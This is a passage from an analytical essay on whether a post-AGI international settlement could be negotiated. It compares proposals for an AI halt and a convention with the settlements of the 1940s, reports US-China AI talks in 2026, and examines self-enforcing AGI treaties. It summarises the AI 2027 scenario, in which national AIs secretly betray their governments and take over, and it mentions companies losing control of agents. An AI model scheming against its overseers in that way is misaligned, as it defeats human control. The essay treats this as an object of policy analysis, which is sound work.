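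Verification would start with AI chips. Intelligence agencies and police would locate existing ones, and inspectors would track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the monitored chips. An undeclared facility would be a violation whatever its owner was doing there, as an undeclared uranium mine would have been under the 1946 plan for atomic energy.

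The research ban would be harder to check. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research, and they want to rely on interviews, whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work. They may be right that these methods would expose a large programme, but a small group working on theory would be harder to detect because it needs very little equipment.

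MacAskill's convention would also need something like this inspection system. A government can't prove that it has paused for a month unless other governments know where its chips are and what they are running. The work of tracking this would have to start well before the pause.

If a country outside the agreement tried to build superintelligence, members would use export controls and sanctions, and could then take stronger measures to disrupt the work. These measures might succeed against a small country, but using them against the United States or China could mean war. The agreement would therefore depend mostly on both of those countries continuing to want it.

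The halt would have no fixed end. Conditions for lifting it might include several years of success in solving problems in AI alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend), a consensus among experts on how to align superintelligence, and good controls against misuse. The two leading governments would presumably have to agree that these conditions had been met. Scher and colleagues recognise that either government might leave the agreement earlier if it feared a secret project elsewhere.

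Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead, that inspections might leak secrets and that governments could abuse their new powers, but they think a race to superintelligence would create a greater risk of dictatorship. They also say that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and suggest starting with smaller steps towards transparency. They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify a halt. Someone who thought the chance was far smaller might still want the inspections, but would have less reason to accept decades without new general AI.

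### The treaty in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes an international settlement in one of its two endings. The United States slows down to make its AI safer, then reaches a deal with China in 2028, with superintelligent systems advising both sides. The two countries agree to build a jointly designed AI to enforce the treaty. But China's AI has its own goals and secretly betrays the Chinese government in return for resources in space. Around 2030 the Chinese government falls, and countries join a federal world government that carries the UN's name but is plainly under American control.

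In the other ending, the two countries make a similar deal, but neither country's AI is loyal to it. People believe the treaty has ended the arms race, but it has helped the AIs take over.

The scenario is useful mainly for showing that a government could not safely rely on an AI negotiator whose loyalty it could not check. It does not explain what most of the treaty says, who could amend it or how it got through the US Senate. It covers the world government in a sentence or two, with little about why countries such as India or France would join. Negotiators in 1919 and 1945 spent most of their time on these matters.

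### What governments had agreed by December 2026

Actual agreements were far more modest. In September 2026, Chinese and American officials held the first dialogue on AI within their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from Taiwan's UDN.

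Presidents Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met in Washington later that month. They agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold another dialogue in November. They also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to the White House account in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Two days after the announcement, China's foreign ministry was still calling it AI and said that the UN should be the main channel for governing it (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)).

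The public statements left most of the incident channel undefined. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether an "incident" meant a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on. A likely case would be an AI agent that broke into websites in the other country. A channel could help because the other government might otherwise mistake an accident for a deliberate attack.

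Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the United States had tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced AI chips. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" on AI but "didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)).

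Bessent reported the most specific result, telling CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. He first said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that the technology makes, and later that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a person involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The second version would allow an autonomous drone to choose its own targets in a small engagement. Neither government put the understanding in a written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so it is hard to know which version they meant. The spoken assurances about NATO in 1990 caused decades of argument for much the same reason.

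The next official dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN. Bessent had said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. It is unclear whether the meeting took place that day or what came of it. By December 2026 the two countries had a dialogue, a planned incident channel and a spoken understanding about military use, but they had not agreed on inspections, penalties or any limit on AI development.

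On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six American technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on superintelligence, under which the companies are to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). No other government is a party to it, and nobody can enforce it in court.

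### The case against a binding settlement

Trump has rejected binding international rules, saying around the time of the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, although he also called for careful oversight (VOA). He has been less consistent about regulation in general. That same week he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted regulation, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

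His main argument is that the United States is winning. In September he said the country was at least a year, perhaps a year and a half, ahead of China, and that China wanted to slow it down for that reason. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters (CBS News). Bessent also argues that a lead for American companies is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

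These are serious objections to MIRI's halt, which would give up the lead, and to any project that shared American technology with China. They are much weaker against MacAskill's convention. If the United States is a year ahead, a one-month pause would use up about a twelfth of its lead. The lead would also be a reason to negotiate now, since the United States might get worse terms once China caught up. But Trump would have to believe that an intelligence explosion was a danger to the United States as well as an opportunity, and he calls the technology "almost completely good".

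Other sceptics doubt that a binding settlement is possible. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" (The Straits Times). Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September agreements may be close to the most that US-China relations allow. He says China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up (VOA). A government in that position has little reason to accept terms that would keep it second, as the Soviet Union showed in 1946.

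Some people don't expect an intelligence explosion at all. The reader who criticised MacAskill's plan thought many world leaders would see a treaty about one as a waste of time. Other leaders might make generous promises because they never expected to have to keep them. That could make an early treaty easier to sign, but their governments might well abandon it once the explosion began.

American politics could still change the government's position. Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress on 3 November, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Democratic Representative Yassamin Ansari wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence (VOA). Trump could veto such a law, and it would not bind China. A treaty could bind China, but it would need Republican votes in the Senate and a president willing to negotiate it. Trump has said he will not allow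 strong rules to control the technology.

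## Which features of the postwar periods a post-AGI settlement would share

### Concentrated power

In 1945 the United States produced about 60 per cent of the industrial world's output, by Daniel Sargent's estimate, and its main allies depended on its money. American companies lead in AI today, but by a much smaller margin. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into an index. By this measure, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by four to fourteen months, with an average of seven.

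Other estimates are close to this. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the gap at six and a half months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns that it could reach nine months because of American export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on another model's answers). All of these estimates are shorter than the year or more that Trump has claimed.

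Some measures show almost no gap between the best American and Chinese models. Stanford's AI Index for 2026 put the difference at 2.7 per cent, according to Caixin Global (2026). In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) described as practically equal to Anthropic's most advanced model at a fraction of the cost. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, found it significantly weaker than the latest frontier models at cyber tasks. The choice of test probably explains much of the disagreement. In one test that El Financiero reports, seven models built a website for an imaginary coffee business, and most of them got full marks for function, so the result is little help in judging which model is ahead.

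The leading American companies are even closer to one another. In a May 2026 table, Epoch AI (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro 159 points, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 157, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156 and Meta's Muse Spark 155, with overlapping margins of error. The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the four-point gap between the first and last of these models equals three or four months of progress.

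Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed models by an average of four months in early 2026. The gap was also 8 points, which would take nearly seven months to gain at the usual pace, so the lag in months depends on how one calculates it.

So no country or company has a lead in AI models comparable to the American economic lead of 1945. The American lead in computing power is much larger than the American lead in models. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power as China, and argues that Chinese companies could not keep up without American help, above all American chips. Their reliance on the United States resembles Britain's dependence on American money in 1944, except that Britain was an ally.

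Power is also more spread out within each country. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading companies in the United States and dozens of strong ones in China. A settlement would have to cover all of them, and possibly companies that do not exist yet.

### A leader that expects to pull further ahead

In Ikenberry's theory, a victor accepts limits on its power partly because it expects its lead to shrink. A country leading in AGI might instead expect its lead to grow. In Forethought's essay on path dependence, MacAskill argues that AI capabilities would grow at an increasing rate during an intelligence explosion, so even a small lead could soon become decisive. A government that believed this would have little reason to give up power now for security later, unless it feared a disaster along the way.

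A country would have some reason to fear a race to superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that a country in such a race might lose it, provoke a war or lose control of its own AI.

An example shows how large that fear would have to be. Suppose other countries offer the leader a permanent 40 per cent share of the world's future resources. If it refuses, it will hold 80 per cent, unless a disaster leaves it with nothing. Refusing is worth 80 × (1 − p) per cent on average, where p is the chance of disaster, so the leader should accept only if it thinks disaster is more likely than not. A government that pessimistic would probably want to stop the work altogether.

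The calculation assumes that the leader values every extra share of resources equally. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) uses a more cautious rule, under which every tenfold increase in resources is worth the same amount, so the harm of losing nearly everything far outweighs the benefit of winning. If a disaster left the leader in the illustration with 1 per cent instead of nothing, the leader should take the 40 per cent share once p passed about 16 per cent.

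In the essay's example, the United States and China each have an even chance of dominating the world. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser one. Under the cautious rule, this gamble is worth only as much to each country as a guaranteed 100 units, while an even split would give each of them 5,000. Both would prefer the even split unless one side's chance of winning exceeded about 92 per cent.

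The case for sharing depends largely on whether governments value resources in this way. They may when the resources go towards their citizens' living standards, since an immensely rich country gains less from becoming richer. Military power is different, because a country with half the world's resources still has to worry about the country with the other half. The case for sharing is therefore weaker than the example suggests, though probably stronger than in the first illustration.

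Under either rule, the gains from such a deal shrink as it becomes clearer who will win. A government that is almost certain of victory will offer very little. Uncertainty about who will win could thus give governments some of the incentive to compromise that expected decline gives them in Ikenberry's theory, but only while the uncertainty lasts.

By contrast, American thinking about China favors a large lead in AI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as they lead authoritarian countries, so they should make that lead as large as possible. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. The policies she examined seemed to imply that a larger lead was always better. A larger lead would leave more room for a pause, but it would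 also give the United States less reason to share power permanently.

### Exhaustion and crisis

No war has worn down the countries that would negotiate over AGI. By 1945 much of Europe was in ruins, and Britain gave up Keynes's clearing union partly because it needed an American loan. Today governments and companies are spending heavily, and worldwide AI investment is about $582 billion, according to Stanford's index as reported by Caixin Global. China can therefore refuse the kind of terms that Britain had to accept.

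The legal scholar Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, argues that "major change in the institutions of global order requires crisis". He notes that the League of Nations followed the First World War, the United Nations followed the Second, and the IAEA followed the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

His list does not show that a crisis is enough to produce an institution. The bombing of Hiroshima led first to the failed talks of 1946, and the IAEA came eleven years after those talks, with far weaker powers than the original plan had proposed. The list also includes only institutions that followed crises, so it leaves out the crises that produced none.

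Chesterman names one exception, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricted the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Scientists had reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica only two years earlier, but it had not yet caused a disaster that governments had to recover from. A few companies made most of the chemicals, and substitutes were within reach.

The exception weakens his claim less than it first appears to, because the protocol was hardly a major change in the global order. It covered one group of products and did not change the distribution of power among states. It does suggest that a clear warning can be enough to produce a narrow treaty when the remedy is affordable. Limits on dangerous uses of AI might fit that description, but an agreement on who controls AGI would not. Chesterman also mentions climate change, where scientists largely agree on the problem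 but governments still find it hard to act.

The AI incidents of 2026 served partly as a warning. After several cases of unpredictable and disturbing behaviour by AI systems, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI supported some kind of slowdown, but neither the US nor the Chinese government seemed willing to follow, according to El Financiero. By then, worries about cyberattacks had led the Trump administration to arrange government checks of frontier models before release. Chesterman notes that the checks were voluntary and the tests classified. The United States and China then agreed to set up an incident channel.

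These steps are real, but they require little of governments. The attack on Hugging Face showed that companies could lose control of their agents, but it didn't show voters what a much worse failure would look like. In 1945 the danger of world wars was obvious, whereas experts still disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is. A more destructive incident might change that, but it might also make governments suspect one another, so a crisis would not necessarily produce a good agreement.

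### Time to prepare

MacAskill's proposed convention would last a month, slightly longer than the Bretton Woods conference. But the Bretton Woods and San Francisco conferences were short because officials had done years of work beforehand.

An intelligence explosion would leave less time for that work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade. It illustrates this by imagining the events since 1925 happening ten times as fast. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The UN, the IMF, the World Bank, NATO and the forerunner of the European Union all appear within eight months. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy has twenty minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

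People and institutions would not speed up to match. MacAskill and Moorhouse give another version of the thought experiment, in which technology changes at its historical pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. As a small example of rigid schedules, they note that in 2020 American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the law required fifteen days' public notice.

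If technology advanced at ten times its normal pace, a treaty that took three years to draft would come into force after thirty years' worth of invention. Its negotiators would be like delegates in 1945 trying to write rules for the technology of 1975. AI could help by drafting clauses and working out their consequences, but ministers would still have to understand the text and legislatures would have to approve it. The pause in AI development that MacAskill proposes would help more than faster drafting, but governments would still need to do much of the work before this acceleration began, as the planners of the 1940s did before the war ended.

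The end of the Second World War was easier to anticipate than AGI is. By 1944, planners could see that the war would end fairly soon, and they knew that their bargaining position would change when it did. AGI could be twenty years away, and a busy government can easily ignore a deadline that distant. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, the combined estimate was a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Rendall and colleagues report that many people now expect AGI within a decade and that a few think it is already here.

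Keynes and White worked for governments that would sign the Bretton Woods agreement, so they knew what their ministers might accept. Most of the detailed drafts for a post-AGI settlement have been written by researchers outside government. Their work could still be useful, as the private Commission to Study the Organization of Peace was to the planners of the UN, but only if officials take it up.

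### Who would have no part

Most of the colonial world had no part in the settlements of the 1940s. Former colonies now have their own governments and seats at the UN, but many still have little say over AI. In 2024 the United Nations found that only the G7 countries belonged to all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, and that about a hundred countries belonged to none. Chesterman, who cites this count, was the principal researcher for the UN body that published it.

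He argues that AI rules must be global to work, because companies can move to countries with looser rules and criminals can hide where they are. This is a better argument for getting every country to follow the rules than for letting every country write them. The settlements of the 1940s mostly survived, although small states and colonies had little influence on their main terms.

Open-weight models could make it riskier to exclude a country from a settlement than it was in 1946. A country with no part in that year's atomic talks would have needed uranium, large plants and years of work to build a bomb, whereas one outside an AI settlement might only need to download a model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which the Chinese model GLM-5.3 studied security fixes for the Firefox browser that developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working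 attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each.

Open models are six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber skills. Excluded countries, and criminals inside any country, could therefore get today's most dangerous cyber skills within a year if developers keep releasing models openly. They would still lack the chips to train the next frontier model themselves. A settlement among only a few countries could perhaps control frontier training, but it would need many more countries to control how people use the resulting models.

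### The power of private companies

In 1946 the US government owned the atomic bombs it was offering to give up, which its agencies and contractors had built on its orders. Private companies now decide which frontier AI systems to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release them. Chesterman considers this shift from public to private control the greatest obstacle to coordinated action. He also observes that technology companies increasingly accept regulation in principle but oppose specific proposals.

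Governments have not found a good way to deal with this internationally. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, UN members committed to making their laws on digital technology comply with human rights law, but only "called on" technology companies to respect those rights.

But governments can still overrule companies. American export controls have limited which chips Chinese developers can buy. In January 2025 the Biden administration restricted exports of the weights of some advanced models, but the Trump administration declined to enforce that rule. Early in 2026 Anthropic and the US Defense Department quarrelled publicly after Amodei asked the department not to use the company's Claude model for lethal decisions or mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic was trying to set terms for its own government, which no contractor on the Manhattan Project could have done.

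Businesses have opposed postwar settlements before. New York bankers fought the IMF in 1945 and lost, while business groups helped to defeat the International Trade Organization. AI companies would have more influence than either group had, because they possess the technology and much of the expertise needed to inspect it. Their support could make an agreement much easier to carry out. If they opposed it, two governments might sign a treaty that neither could enforce at home without nationalising or closely supervising its leading companies.

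### Deciding in ignorance

The negotiators of every postwar settlement wrote rules for a future they misjudged. Most delegates in San Francisco knew nothing of the atomic bomb, and hardly anyone at Bretton Woods expected that the United States would need to devalue the dollar. But they understood war and money from long experience, while negotiators dealing with AGI would be writing rules for weapons nobody has invented, resources nobody can yet use and possibly new kinds of minds.

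Ignorance of the outcome can help negotiators reach a fair bargain. A homeowner and an insurer can make a deal only before they know whether lightning will strike the house. Two governments that don't know which of them will lead after AGI can likewise insure each other by agreeing to share. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* concludes that deals made under this uncertainty tend to reflect mutual benefit more than bargaining power.

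It can also lead people to sell something valuable for almost nothing. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with very high inflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost at once, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. Forethought uses this case as a warning about private deals over future resources. Governments could make a similar mistake if their officials knew much less about AGI than the companies or countries they were negotiating with.

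One precaution is to make an agreement temporary. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after thirty years, partly because its signatories did not know how valuable Antarctica's resources would be. A post-AGI agreement might likewise cover only the resources that people could use in the next twenty years.

An expiry date would limit the damage from a bad agreement by letting negotiators correct its terms, but it would also make a good agreement less reliable. If one country had become much stronger by the time the agreement expired, it could demand much better terms, and the weaker side would lose the protection it had counted on. Both sides might race for advantage as the date approached.

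### An agreement that enforces itself

States in the twentieth century could break any agreement if they were willing to bear the consequences. AGI might change this. In Forethought's essay on path dependence, MacAskill describes how a dominant country, alliance or world government could use AGI to keep a constitution in force indefinitely. He takes the idea from Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman. It has four steps:

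1. The government trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. It gives the AGI the power to enforce the constitution. The AGI might run the country directly, or every military and police robot might obey the constitution and ask the AGI to settle disputes.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in several places, so that nobody can easily destroy them all.
4. As the working systems learn and change, it reloads the original AGI to check that they still have the same goals.

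MacAskill compares the last step to conjuring up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and asking them what the US constitution means.

Two countries could enforce a treaty in much the same way. Each would need to confirm that all of the other's military and police AIs were loyal to the treaty. That would require reading an AI's goals from its internal workings, which researchers cannot yet do reliably.

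This would remove some of the ways people have repaired earlier settlements. An AGI trained on the founders' intentions might have treated an abstention in the Security Council as a veto and rejected the Japanese cabinet's reinterpretation of Article 9. If such a system had enforced the Bretton Woods agreement in 1971, President Nixon could not have stopped the exchange of dollars for gold, which would have had to continue until the United States ran out of gold or Congress changed the price.

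A self-enforcing treaty would also have advantages. For example, an AGI bound to enforce the Budapest Memorandum might have prevented Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Such enforcement would preserve good and bad agreements equally firmly, so it would be very important for the founding text to include a workable amendment procedure, which the AGI could also enforce.

MacAskill thinks a government could turn a brief hold on power into an indefinite one, even without a mechanism for permanent rule at the start. A world government that was fairly sure of holding power for ten years could use them to secure another twenty, and then use the twenty to secure forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If he is right, people could pass the point of no return before anyone had built the technology for permanent rule.

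Whether the hold became permanent would depend on how the risk changed from one stage to the next. To reach escape velocity, rulers would have to become safer faster than new dangers appeared. Suppose the first stage lasts ten years, each later stage lasts twice as long as the one before, and every stage carries a 10 per cent chance that the government loses power. The government would have about a 48 per cent chance of surviving seven stages, or 1,270 years, and would almost certainly fall eventually. If the chance of losing power instead started at 10 per cent and halved at every stage, the government would have about an 81 per cent chance of never losing it.

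MacAskill gives several reasons why a post-AGI settlement might last. A digital copy of a ruler need not die, as rulers always have. A government might stop new generations from changing their parents' values by designing its future citizens, most of whom could be AIs, to approve of it. New inventions, which have upset old regimes, would become rarer once people had discovered most of what there is to discover. Foreign rivals would matter less if one power dominated the world, or if defence became so much easier than attack that nobody could conquer anyone.

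He isn't confident that any of this will happen. He guesses that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in how good the long-run future could be, but this is a personal judgement that nobody can test. The argument depends only on the weaker claim that governments will try to entrench themselves if they can, and there is plenty of historical evidence for that.

### Reasons to doubt that it would last

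AI progress may be too gradual for any of this to happen suddenly. Epoch AI finds that the best models' scores on its index of tests have risen in a straight line since September 2024. The rise is faster than the 6 points a year gained by models without step-by-step reasoning, but it is not accelerating, as it would in an intelligence explosion. This evidence is limited, because an explosion could still come later and the index does not measure how much AI is speeding up research. Sceptics whom Rendall and colleagues cite also argue that even brilliant ideas have to pass through procurement and production before they change anything. With slower progress, governments could correct a bad agreement as they went along, much as they have corrected earlier ones.

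A country's lead in AI may also stay short. Spies could steal the leading country's advances, and rivals could develop countermeasures. The political scientist James Fearon argues that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome the measures that protect a country's nuclear deterrent. Chinese companies have stayed within about a year of the American frontier despite having far less computing power. If leads stay this short, no country will be able to impose a constitution on the world.

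Short leads make a permanent world government less likely but do little to prevent permanent dictatorships within countries, because a government could still use AGI to entrench itself at home. Two evenly matched powers could also create lock-in by signing a self-enforcing treaty.

Enforcement may fail. Forethought considers the simplest method, in which two powers grow in step and each retaliates if the other breaks the terms. This works only if each can see what the other is doing, neither can win with a single move, and both care enough about the future. American and Soviet arms control relied on similar conditions. The two governments limited missile defences so that each would remain vulnerable to the other. AI makes the first two conditions harder to meet, because a country might develop a decisive technology in secret.

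The other methods depend more heavily on AI. Each country could hand control to systems that would retaliate, or damage their own side, if it broke the agreement, or the two countries could jointly build an impartial military force run by AI. Forethought is unsure whether any of this would work but is "more hopeful than not". That seems too optimistic for a deal made early in an intelligence explosion. The systems would be new and largely untested, and leaders would have to trust them with their country's survival while developers still cannot guarantee that an AI will do what they intend.
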